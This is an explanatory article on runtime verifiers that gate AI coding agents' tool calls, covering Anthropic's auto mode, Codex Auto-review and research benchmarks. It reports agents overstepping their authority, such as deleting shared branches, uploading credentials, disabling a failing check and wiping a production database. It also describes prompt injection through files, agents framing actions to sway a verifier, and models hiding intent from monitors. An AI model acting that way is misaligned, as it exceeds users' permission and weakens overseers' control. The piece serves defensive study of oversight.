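# Runtime value checks on AI agents' actions: false blocks, evasion and optimization pressure

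## What a runtime value check is

A runtime value check is an automated test of an AI agent's proposed action before it takes effect. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools and reading the results. The tools let it run commands, edit files, send messages or make payments. A second component, the verifier, compares each proposed action with a norm and allows or blocks it. The norm can be a broad value such as avoiding harm, a written rule, or the limits of what the user has permitted.

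The practical reason to check actions as well as words is that a user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent that misreads a request may have destroyed a colleague's work before anyone reads its account of the session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the AI company's coding agent, lists incidents from an internal log: an agent deleted branches of code on a remote server, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another attempted to change the structure of a live database. The company attributes all of these to overeagerness, meaning the model was trying to help and took more initiative than the user intended.

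### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in an ordinary program, often called a harness, which carries out the actions requested in the text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a context from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message. The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness executes the call, appends the output to the context and queries the model again. This cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another call.

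An agent can take many actions between two messages from the user. In a sample session in Anthropic's developer documentation, the user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, and runs the tests again before reporting back. The harness executes five tool calls in response to the user's one-sentence request. Bolin notes that larger jobs can involve hundreds.

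Each of those calls goes through the harness before it reaches the computer. Because the model requests an action and a separate program carries it out, a check can run between the request and the action.

### The gate and its four verdicts

That place is the gate: the point in the loop where an action needs approval before it runs. At step *t* the verifier receives a context *c* and a proposed action *a*, and returns a verdict

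V(*c*, *a*) ∈ {allow, revise, block, ask}.

If the verdict is allow, the harness executes *a* and adds the action and its result to *c* to form the context for step *t* + 1. If the verdict is revise or block, *a* does not run, and a message from the verifier replaces the result. If the verdict is ask, the loop waits for a person to decide whether *a* runs.

One incident in Anthropic's log can illustrate all four. Software teams keep parallel versions of their code, called branches, on each developer's machine and on a shared server. A user tells the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches on the shared server, builds a search pattern that matches the old ones, and proposes a command to delete every match.

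If the verifier allows the action, the server deletes the branches, and the agent reads a confirmation and moves on. That is the right outcome if the user had earlier named those branches and said they could be deleted, but a mistake if the user gave only the four-word instruction.

A revise verdict stops the deletion and tells the agent why and what to change. For example, it might say that the instruction does not clearly extend to the shared server, so the agent should keep to branches on the user's own machine. The agent then proposes a narrower command, which goes through the gate as a new action. A block verdict also stops the deletion but offers no amended version. The agent can continue with other parts of the task or report that it could not finish. With an ask verdict, the user sees the proposed deletion and decides whether to allow it. Approval releases the command and supplies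 the missing authorization.

Anthropic would have this command blocked because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local copies. One could argue for "ask" instead, since a single question would clear up what the user meant. The choice depends largely on whether anyone is there to answer.

In practice, revise and block differ less than the notation suggests. According to Anthropic's documentation, an agent typically responds to a denial by trying a different approach or reporting that it could not proceed, so even a bare block often leads the agent to revise. A gate also needs a rule for when no verdict arrives. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a guide for Codex users, specifies that the action does not run if the review session fails, times out, or produces output that the software cannot parse.

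In the notation, *c* is only what designers choose to give the verifier, which may be much less than the agent has read. If it leaves out the earlier message in which the user named the branches, the verifier cannot tell whether the deletion was authorized.

### Trained values, sandboxes, monitoring and human approval

Developers have other ways to keep an agent within bounds, and people often run them together with the gate.

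Training shapes what the agent proposes. An agent with sound judgement about other people's work would show the user a list of old branches and ask which to delete, and the gate would have nothing to stop. Training also affects steps that no verifier examines. However, if the agent still proposes a bad action, training does nothing to block it. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes the assurance from training as statistical rather than formal, because the training data are a thin sample of an effectively unlimited range of interactions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's main agent is optimized to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The paper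 argues that a separate model call that only decides whether an action should run is easier to evaluate and improve.

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on the agent's commands, such as no network access and no writing outside one folder. With the network off, the agent cannot delete a branch on the shared server, whatever reasons it gives. A verifier built on a language model cannot guarantee that. But a sandbox restricts actions by what they touch, not by whether the user wants them. Once the agent has network access and the right credentials, the sandbox lets it delete the branch even if the user would have forbidden it. Many systems therefore check actions that would go outside the sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, Trębacz and colleagues count 9,280 that stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review, and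 720 that went to the verifier. A sandbox can also leave some tools uncovered. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex provides, and tools from outside servers must have their own safeguards.

Monitoring after the fact means reading the record of what an agent has done. A monitor can see the results and the whole session, so it can detect a pattern that no single action reveals, and the agent doesn't have to wait for it. Monitoring comes too late to prevent an irreversible deletion, but a gate is a poor substitute for it when the concern is deliberate concealment. Trębacz and colleagues say their verifier does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intent, since such a model can make a harmful request look benign or do its damage inside the sandbox. For that threat they want complementary monitoring, including of the model's written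 reasoning.

When an agent asks for approval, the user can clarify what they meant by "old branches" or extend the agent's permission. Only the user can do this; an automatic verifier has to infer both from what the user has already written. But Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts, and describes a fatigue in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had avoided prompts for a large class of actions by writing a rule that allowed every command beginning with "python". An automatic verifier can examine the five-hundredth action of a session overnight, when the user is away.

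### Counting the errors

A careful user could still accept 93% of prompts if nearly all of them concerned harmless commands. The base rate is the share of actions that deserved a refusal, and most figures about verifiers are hard to interpret without it.

The counts below are invented and assume an agent that proposes 10,000 actions. "Stopped" covers revise, block and ask, because in each case the verifier does not itself approve the action as proposed.

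| | Stopped | Ran | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates the norm | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

A false block is a legitimate action that the verifier stops. A miss is a violating action that runs, whether the verifier allowed it or never received it. The table has 99 false blocks and 20 misses. Recall is the share of violating actions that the verifier stops, here 80 out of 100, or 80%, and the miss rate is the remaining 20%. The false-block rate is the share of legitimate actions that the verifier stops, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. The base rate is the share of all actions that violate the norm, which is also 1%.

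Even with a false-block rate of 1%, 99 of the verifier's 179 stops, more than half, block legitimate actions. If violations fall to one action in a thousand and the verifier stays equally accurate, it stops 8 violations and about 100 legitimate actions, so more than nine in ten of its stops are wrong.

Coverage is the share of consequential actions that reach the verifier. When coverage is incomplete, the verifier's measured recall can also overstate the share of violations the whole system catches. If 8 of the 20 misses ran inside a sandbox and never reached the verifier, it received 92 violating actions and stopped 80. Its recall on those actions would be 87%, but the system as a whole would catch 80% of violations.

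Evaluations often measure false blocks and misses on separate samples. Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 tool calls made by its employees' agents, and misses on 52 overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Each sample suits its purpose, but the two together can't be used to estimate the base rate of overeager actions.

### Origins in robotics and reinforcement learning

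The idea of checking an autonomous system's decisions before they take effect is older than language models. According to Communications of the ACM, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, brought a three-part project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 that led to software meant to hold armed robots to the same laws of war and rules of engagement as human soldiers. Its "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits, sat between the robot's controller and its actuators. When the controller issued a command to use lethal force, the governor first tested the command against a set of prohibitions and suppressed it if it violated any of them. It then looked for an obligation that required force, and suppressed the command if there was none. The governor reported the constraint at fault so that the robot or its commander could replan. In one simulation,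 a drone came upon enemy soldiers at a funeral and the controller issued a command to attack, but the governor suppressed it because of a prohibition on attacks near cultural sites. The design relied on the strong assumption that the robot could already tell a combatant from a civilian. Arkin later told Robohub that his group had developed an "intervening" governor for health care.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, produced a more mathematical version. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a "shield" in advance from two ingredients: a safety specification in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or never happen, and a coarse model of how the environment can respond. From these they work out the set *W* of states from which the system can stay safe whatever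 the environment does. A shield placed before the learner offers it only actions that lead to states in *W*. A shield placed after the learner passes the chosen action *a* if it leads into *W*, and otherwise substitutes an action *a*′ that does. (A revise verdict differs here, since it hands the problem back to the agent.)

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres. Water can flow in at up to 2 litres a second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because the valve might not be free to close before the tank overflows. They prove that the shield enforces the specification, and that it forbids an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. Both results depend on the model being correct. The shield must also stay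 on after training, because the trained policy may still choose unsafe actions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continues work on the method by pairing the shield with a learned model of the environment.

For an instruction like "clean up old branches", no formula captures which branches the user meant, and nobody has a finite model of everything a command can do to a company's servers. Researchers knew about this difficulty before language models came into use. *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2020) argues that certification before deployment cannot be enough for agents that learn and revise their goals. It also cites the observation that specifying what to monitor is the biggest bottleneck for runtime checks.

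Developers of language-model agents mostly replaced the formula with another model that judges actions, at first moral classifiers in text games and later verifiers for coding agents. Ramnauth and colleagues make the link to robotics explicit. In their design, an observer model evaluates each candidate action of a base model against external constraints, then filters it, has the base model generate another, or redirects the interaction. They have applied the design to small talk, autism therapy at home and calming conflicts in schools. They claim no absolute guarantee, because the state of a conversation is uncertain and social norms are hard to define exactly. Trębacz and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in their verifier for coding agents, which is more expressive than traditional security systems but not deterministic. It can weigh what a user probably meant by a vague instruction,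 but their own testers found cases in which they could mislead it into approving a command.

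## What the verifier judges: harm, values, rules or permission

A verifier's verdict depends on what it was designed to judge. When an agent proposes to delete old branches from a shared server, as in the earlier example, the verifier could estimate the damage, compare the deletion with a stated value such as respect for colleagues' work, look for a company rule about shared branches, or check whether the user's instruction covers that server. All four approaches suggest caution here, but they give different answers for many other actions.

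### Four questions about one action

In the invented cases below, an agent works for a user at a company.

| Proposed action | Harmful? | Against a stated value? | Against a rule? | Permitted by the user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While fixing a test, rename files in an unrelated folder to a tidier scheme | No | No | No | No |
| Delete a database that the user named and asked to have deleted | Destructive | No | No | Yes |
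| Publish a small, correct fix at the user's request while the company has frozen releases | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tell a customer, as the user instructed, that a delayed order has shipped | Slightly | Yes, honesty | No | Yes |

A verifier that judges only harm would allow the renaming, even though nobody asked for it. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, labels such harmless, unrequested actions "unrelated" and reserves "unsafe" for actions with serious effects beyond the task.

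The same verifier might stop the database deletion, which the user explicitly requested. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that intercepts tool calls and rates the risk of each on a five-level scale. It represents an action by its category, tool, description, parameters, raw command, session and time. None of these fields is meant to record the user's authorization, so the system can consider authorization only if it appears in the session history. Filters for dangerous content are even less reliable for judging permission. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that one such filter allowed 72 of 80 requests that lacked valid authorization.

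Permission alone isn't enough either. The user may have no power to lift the release freeze, and the user's instruction does not make the shipping message true. A verifier can instead require an action to pass every check separately, as *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) does for language models that advise the operators of industrial plants. If a model correctly diagnoses a loss of cooling in a reactor but proposes a step that exceeds its authority, the proposal fails however useful it would have been, because a good result on one check cannot offset a failure on another. ADMITBench is a draft framework with two simulated plants, so it shows how to structure such a test but not whether the test works in a real plant. Requiring an action to pass every check also increases false blocks. If four independent checks each wrongly stop 1% of legitimate actions, together they stop almost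 4%.

Deployed systems often mix these questions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier for actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. The first two criteria concern harm, and the third roughly stands in for permission. Other checks address none of the four questions. The verifier in *Look Before You Leap* (2026) tests whether a command is valid as written, for example whether the installed program accepts the options given, but doesn't judge whether anyone should run it.

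### A moral classifier in text adventures

Early experiments on judging an agent's actions against values used games. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) used 25 text adventures by Infocom, a 1980s games company. The player types short commands, reads what happens and earns points for solving puzzles. The scoring is a poor moral guide, because 17.2% of the actions that earned points in human experts' walkthroughs were immoral.

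To measure conduct, a group of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marking the morally significant events. Each annotation records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder is a 3, theft a 2 and attempted theft a 1. "Bad" means that something counts against the action, even if other considerations could outweigh it. An agent's immorality score for one playthrough is the sum of the seriousness ratings of its harmful actions towards others.

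The agent had two parts. GPT-2, an early language model, proposed plausible commands, and a second network learned by trial and error to estimate *Q*(*c*, *a*), the reward to expect from taking action *a* in context *c*. The verifier was RoBERTa, another small language model of that period, which the researchers had fine-tuned on everyday situations labelled for commonsense morality. They put "I" in front of each candidate command to make a sentence, and the model returned a score *f*(*a*) for how immoral it was. The agent then chose between commands by an adjusted value:

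*Q*′(*c*, *a*) = *Q*(*c*, *a*) − γ · **1**[*f*(*a*) > τ]

The bracketed term is 1 if the score exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise, and the penalty γ was 10. Suppose stealing a lamp has an estimated value of 6 and buying one a value of 2. If only the theft exceeds the threshold, its value drops to −4 and the agent buys the lamp. A penalty this large works almost like a block, except that the agent still takes one of the available commands if they all exceed the threshold.

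| | Immorality per playthrough | Share of available points |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the morality model | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Agent with the morality model | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Agent with the true labels in place of the model | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

Immorality fell by 39%, while the score hardly changed. The paper's text also gives a fall of 64%, but its own averages do not support that figure. Two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for about half of the reduction, and immorality rose in three games.

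Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that an artificial conscience need not reduce performance. That holds for the agents they tested, but those agents earned less than 4% of the points. An agent that solves so few puzzles rarely reaches a stage where it must do something wrong to progress. The experts' walkthroughs contain few unnecessary immoral actions but still have an immorality total of 14.12, so finishing the games probably requires some immoral actions.

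The run with the true labels shows that most of the remaining immorality came from the classifier's mistakes. RoBERTa scored only 63.4% on a hard test set of moral questions. Its score *f* also depends only on the action, whereas *Q* takes the context into account too, so *f* is the same for "I take the bread" whether the bread is the player's own or a starving stranger's. Deducting reward after an immoral action instead can take the consequences into account, but in these tests it reduced immorality less, to 2.15.

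The researchers also replaced the morality model with one that rates how pleasant a situation is, to approximate utilitarian judgement. Overall immorality was higher, at 2.44, but immorality from the most serious acts fell from 0.054 to 0.040. The choice of value for the verifier therefore affects which kinds of immoral acts get past it.

### Reward against conduct in MACHIAVELLI

In 2023 Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a larger benchmark for measuring the tradeoff between reward and ethical conduct. It has 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenarios, and the player picks from a list of choices. Labels on the choices mark ethical violations such as deception, theft and killing, as well as gains in power and losses to other characters' wellbeing.

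Pan and colleagues trained an agent with an artificial conscience much like the one in Jiminy Cricket. Two years later, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, asked whether classifiers could steer an agent that had already finished training. They mixed two sets of probabilities, one from the trained agent and one from a classifier for a single attribute such as killing:

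π(*a*) = (1 − α) · P_agent(*a*) + α · P_attribute(*a*)

At α = 0 the agent chooses actions only to score points, and at α = 1 the classifier chooses them. The results below come from ten of the games, with violations scaled so that random play gives 100.

| Agent | Share of available points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for points only | 29.7% | 162 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7% | 106 |
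| Steered at run time, α = 0.5 | 15.6% | 100 |
| Steered at run time, α = 1 | 11.9% | 95 |
| Random choice | 12.0% | 100 |

Steering at half strength removes about 62 points of violations and halves the score. At full strength, the agent scores no better than random choice. Mujtaba and colleagues stress that their method produces fewer violations than the artificial conscience, but the margin is small, and the artificial conscience kept nearly all of the score. The advantage of run-time steering is that it can change the value an agent follows without retraining. Its effect is also much larger on the specific attribute it targets. The agent steered away from killing scored 50 on the killing measure, compared with 162 without steering.

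Steering an agent away from one kind of violation can make it commit more of another. Attributes such as killing and physical harm tended to move in the opposite direction from deception and spying, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in the games. A verifier that checks only for killing may therefore push an agent towards deception. The same method can also increase violations, even in an agent trained to avoid them, so whoever sets the target attributes has considerable control over how the agent behaves.

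These experiments used small models, and a text game usually presents a short list of moves whose meaning is clear. Work on language-model agents has since moved to tool use. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) sets up tasks in which two values lead to different tool calls. The task description mentions neither value, and each value has its own checkpoints, which list the expected actions and the visible evidence that the agent took them. The benchmark evaluates agents, but a verifier for a broad value needs similar checkpoints, because it can't tell from the word "honesty" alone which call to stop.

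### Separating moral reasons from the task in GRACE

Both game experiments add the moral score to the quantity the agent uses to choose its next move. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, by Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, objects to this design. It argues that once a single function weighs goals and norms together, people can no longer tell which consideration decided an action, challenge it, or test the moral part separately.

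GRACE splits the decision between three modules. A moral module works out which types of action are permissible. A decision-making module, which contains the original agent, chooses a concrete step that serves the task within those limits. A guard checks that step before it runs and can reject it. A moral advisor outside the system, who may be a user or an expert committee, corrects mistakes and gives reasons for the corrections.

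The moral module works with descriptions such as "protect this information" because moral reasons apply at that level. People have reasons to respect privacy, but none that concern a particular string of text. The module stores defaults of the form *P*(*X*) → φ(*X*), meaning that fact *P* about *X* is a reason to do φ. Some defaults take priority over others. At each step, the module fills in the defaults that fit the current observations and derives the permissible types of action.

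The paper illustrates this with an imaginary therapy assistant, which it does not recommend building yet. Initially, the assistant's defaults are to protect sensitive data and to follow a patient's stated wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Only the privacy default applies, since the patient's location is sensitive, so the assistant protects the location and does nothing else. The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk. The module then adds a default for reporting such risks and ranks it above privacy.

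Next, the patient sends the same message and asks the assistant not to intervene. The new default favours reporting, and the patient's wish counts against it. Neither has been given priority, so the moral module returns both reporting and not reporting as permissible, and the decision-making module chooses between them. If it decides to report and proposes a phone call, the guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service.

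Of the designs discussed here, GRACE explains its verdicts most clearly. An auditor can read the defaults, and the advisor can change one without retraining the agent. But its example also shows two difficulties. When the priorities don't settle a conflict, the moral choice returns to the module that pursues the task, although GRACE was meant to keep moral decisions separate from that module. The guard must also decide whether a concrete action counts as "reporting the risk". Judging whether a paragraph of advice respects a patient's autonomy is much harder than checking a phone number, and the paper accepts that such checks may be "probabilistic at best". Early prototypes exist, but Jahn and colleagues have yet to evaluate the full design, including how much it reduces task performance and how reliably it keeps to the norms.

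### How the verifier knows which values apply

The therapy example depends on the assistant recognising that a message raises privacy and safety concerns. Every verifier needs a way to determine which norms apply to the action it is checking.

The simplest method is to fix the list of harms in advance. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety classifiers such as Llama Guard and WildGuard use 6 to 14 predefined harm categories. These classifiers are fast, and everyone can know the categories beforehand, but the categories don't include a company's refund limit or release freeze.

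An operator's policy can supply those norms when the agent runs, and Anthropic's auto mode has configurable slots for this purpose. Pitis and colleagues estimate that more than 2,000 rules applied to a chatbot that New York City offered to businesses. Putting all the rules in the agent's instructions is unreliable. In one test they cite, models followed over 90% of instructions when given one at a time, but under 60% when given six. They also cite an April 2026 incident in which a coding agent deleted a firm's production database even though its instructions forbade destructive operations.

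Their own verifier takes a list of plain-language questions along with the agent's context and output. It processes the shared text once and answers each question separately with yes, no or "not applicable", so adding a rule cannot change the verdict on another. The questions have to be specific enough to answer from the record, such as "Does the response cite the regulation it is applying?" Someone must first break a broader question, such as whether a response complies with all relevant financial regulations, into smaller ones.

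The verifier returns "not applicable" when a norm is not in force, which is hard to judge. On questions about 50 real phone calls to verify insurance benefits, an early version of the model never gave that answer until the researchers trained it on similar calls. Three of the authors also struggled when they labelled examples drawn from regulations. They often chose "not applicable" where the benchmark's answer was "no", because nobody had told them what triggers each rule. Supplying the triggers resolved most of the disagreements. A policy therefore needs to state when each rule applies as well as what it requires. The label also covers cases where the rule applies but the record contains too little information to judge, and those may deserve human review.

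Permission comes mainly from the user's instruction. *MasDrift* (2026) describes a defence that converts the request into limits before work starts. A separate model is given only the request and the list of available tools, and it writes one rule per tool, stating what the tool may be used on and whether a call should be allowed, confirmed with the user or denied. For "clean up old branches", sensible rules would allow deletion on the user's machine and require confirmation for the shared server. Because this model never receives the files and web pages the agent encounters later, text in them cannot influence the limits. However, the model must interpret a vague request before anyone has looked at the branches.

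The remaining method is inference from context, in which a model works out from the situation what matters. It is the only method that can handle unwritten norms, such as not reading a colleague's private messages while searching for a file. It is also the easiest to mislead, since the context includes whatever the agent has read or written. Two of these designs limit the danger by letting permission change in only one direction. In ADMITBench, an agent's authority may shrink during an incident, for example when a sensor becomes unreliable, but the model cannot expand it by claiming to need more. In one version of the MasDrift defence, an agent that delegates work can pass on its permission or narrow it, but not widen it. The same principle would suit inference in general, since a verifier could use context to become more cautious but require a person's approval before becoming less cautious.

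### Explicit rules and model judgement

Once designers know the relevant norms, they still have to choose how much to spell out. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a document about the conduct of the company's models, gives several reasons for using rules. People can know rules in advance and identify violations more easily, and rules don't depend on the follower's good sense and make manipulation harder. These reasons also apply to a verifier, perhaps more strongly, because someone whose work has been blocked will want to know why. AgentTrust's report on each verdict lists the rules that fired, so the company using it can correct the rule at fault and the same command will get a different verdict next time.

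The objection is that rules cover only the situations their writers imagined. A rule against deleting databases blocks a deletion the user asked for, and a rule against deleting branches does not stop an agent from emptying them. Writers can add exceptions, but each one brings its own unforeseen cases. This weakness may not show up in test results. AgentTrust's 170 rules gave the right verdict in 95.0% of 300 scenarios that Yang put together, and in 96.7% of 630 more varied ones. Yang says the second figure was measured after he patched the rules, so it does not show how well they would handle new scenarios.

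Model judgement can handle such cases because it can take the purpose of a norm into account. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that the company replaced a list of standalone principles with reasons for them, so that its models could apply broad principles to new situations. There is some evidence that precise wording can make verifiers less accurate. Pitis and colleagues tested a 26-billion-parameter model on DynaBench, where a verifier decides whether a dialogue breaks any of a list of rules. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.922 with the original wording and 0.807 when the rules were broken down into narrow yes-or-no questions. The narrow questions may have lost part of what the rules meant.

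Judgement is less predictable than fixed rules, and its errors are harder to find. Even after training on similar calls, the verifiers that Pitis and colleagues tested on the insurance calls approved roughly a fifth of the violations, mostly with high confidence. Jahn and colleagues point to Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million moral judgements from the public, which predicted such judgements accurately but showed systematic biases. An operator can't fix a bias like that by editing a line of policy. *Claude's Constitution* generally favours judgement despite these weaknesses, but it favours firm rules where errors would be severe or where individual judgement may not be robust enough. By that standard, a verifier should have a fixed rule for wiping a live database but can use judgement to decide whether renaming a file was part of the task.

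Most recent designs combine the two. AgentTrust applies its rules first and can send ambiguous cases to a language model, keeping the more severe of the two verdicts. On DynaBench, Pitis and colleagues had their small verifier pick the three rules most likely to have been broken and passed only those to the larger model. The pair scored 0.946, better than either alone. This approach depends on the first stage picking out the right cases. On DynaBench, the three rules always included the broken one. On the insurance calls, sending only the low-confidence verdicts to a second judge would have recovered few of the missed violations, because the verifier was confident in most of the verdicts that missed them.

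## How two deployed verifiers reach a verdict

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents, each with a verifier that combines fixed rules with a model's judgement. The verifier in Claude Code is a setting called auto mode, and the one in Codex is a setting called Auto-review. Both replace a person who would otherwise approve actions one at a time. They differ mainly in which actions they judge. In auto mode, a classifier judges every action that fixed rules have not already settled. With Auto-review, most of the agent's work runs inside a sandbox, and the verifier judges only the actions that need to leave it.

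Both products appeared in spring 2026 and have changed since. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview for Team plan customers. In August, Anthropic made it the default for individual and team subscribers. Since version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode on every plan, according to Anthropic's current documentation.

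### Which actions auto mode judges

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent might be overeager and use a password it happened to find. It might make an honest mistake, such as mistaking a shared server for a test copy. Instructions planted in a file or web page might redirect it towards an attacker's goal, which is called prompt injection. Or the agent might have a goal of its own, though Anthropic says it does not currently see this in practice. The company tuned its classifier to overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had examples of both from internal testing, but a block stops the action whatever the cause.

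Each action passes through up to three tiers. The first tier approves actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file or searching text, and commands that the user has allowed in advance. Auto mode suspends any advance permission broad enough to run arbitrary code, like the "python" rule that some of OpenAI's staff had written. Otherwise, the commands most capable of causing damage would never reach the classifier. Anthropic found that by June 2026 nearly half of its active command-line users had a rule this broad.

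The second tier approves edits to files inside the project folder because developers can review them through version control. The third tier, the classifier, receives everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and file operations elsewhere on the computer.

The tiers determine which actions the classifier judges. If an agent writes a harmful change into a project file, the classifier does not judge the edit, though it may judge a later command that runs or publishes the file. Anthropic has since narrowed this gap by sending edits to certain protected files, such as shell start-up scripts and the agent's own settings, to the classifier even inside the project. The classifier also blocks a commit or push of code that would send secrets out of the repository when run.

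Another gap is that narrow advance permissions, such as permission to run one particular test command, stay in force and can let through a destructive option the user did not foresee. Anthropic provides a setting that suspends these permissions too and sends nearly every shell command to the classifier, but each of those commands must then wait for a verdict.

A few deletions go to a fixed check instead of the classifier. If the agent tries to delete the user's home directory in a terminal session, Claude Code prompts the user and refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes. This fits the principle that firm rules suit the most severe errors.

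### Two stages and one template

The classifier is a language model, originally Claude Sonnet 4.6 and now by default Sonnet 5. In the March design it works in two stages. The first stage outputs yes or no in a single token, without reasoning, and is instructed to err towards blocking. If the output is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the second stage receives the same input, but with a different final instruction to reason carefully before giving a verdict. Most actions clear the first stage, so the system generates reasoning for only a minority of them.

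Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages flag it:

blocked(*a*) = flag₁(*a*) ∧ flag₂(*a*)

The second stage can therefore release actions the first stage flagged, but it cannot catch anything the first stage let through. This is why Anthropic made the first stage so cautious.

Both stages work from a fixed template with slots that customers can fill. Under the fixed instructions, the classifier should judge a command by its real effect rather than its surface text, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should judge the script. It should also treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and read "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an instruction.

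The March template had three slots:

- **Environment** lists the code hosts, storage and internal services that the customer trusts. By default this is only the repository the agent is working in, so an upload to the company's own storage looks like an upload to a stranger until someone adds that storage to the list.
- **Block rules** list what to stop. The default rules, more than twenty in March, cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work.
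- **Exceptions** list harmless actions that a block rule would otherwise catch, such as installing a package that the project already declares.

When the agent tries to delete old branches from a shared server, its command goes to the classifier because it is neither a read nor an edit to a project file. The first stage would probably flag the command, since it destroys something on a shared system. The second stage finds that the block rule on irreversible loss applies and looks for an exception. The default exceptions cover pushing to the session's own branch, but not deleting other branches. The second stage then checks the user's request, "Clean up old branches", which does not mention the shared server, so the block stands and the agent receives the reason.

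The rules also catch errors that do not look destructive at first. In another case from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name. The classifier would block the cancellation because that job could belong to a colleague. In a third case, a deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried it with the check switched off.

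Anthropic has since split the block rules into two kinds. A hard rule applies whatever the user asks for, and the built-in hard rule forbids sending code or secrets outside the trusted environment. A soft rule does not block an action if an exception covers it or the user's request describes that exact action. For example, a user can authorize a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server, by asking the agent to force-push the branch, but not by asking it to "clean up the repo". Each such request normally authorizes one action.

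Users can also tighten the limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that the default rules would allow until the user lifts the restriction in a later message. The agent cannot lift it by judging that a condition has been met. The classifier looks for these restrictions in the transcript at each check, because Anthropic does not store them as rules. Claude Code shortens long transcripts, and if that removes the user's message, the restriction can be lost. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

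### What the classifier does not see

In the March design, Claude Code removes the agent's prose and the results of its tool calls before passing the transcript to the classifier. In the notation used earlier, the context *c* at step *t* consists of the user's messages and the agent's previous actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. An agent might write that the user implicitly approved a deletion earlier, or that a server is definitely its own. Such a claim may mislead the classifier even if the agent made it in good faith.

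Hostile text enters a session mainly through tool results. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address for "validation", and the agent tries to comply. The classifier never reads the file, but it still blocks the action because the agent is trying to send passwords to an outside address and the user did not request it.

Anthropic compared this design with two alternatives on its set of overeager actions. The classifier performed worse when it also received the agent's prose and the tool results. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to frame its actions favourably. When the classifier received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest violations but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic does not give figures for either alternative.

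The classifier mainly loses information about where things came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Its input also shows that the agent listed the branches on a server, but not which branches were there. Under Anthropic's current rules, the classifier therefore blocks a forced deletion if the command refers to a folder through a variable whose value is missing from the classifier's input. The block clears once the agent writes out the full path.

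Anthropic has restored some of the missing information by having Claude Code collect it. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, Claude Code checks whether any such work exists and passes the answer to the classifier. It also checks whether a push is going to a public, private or trusted destination. Since these facts come from the harness, the agent cannot phrase them to its own advantage.

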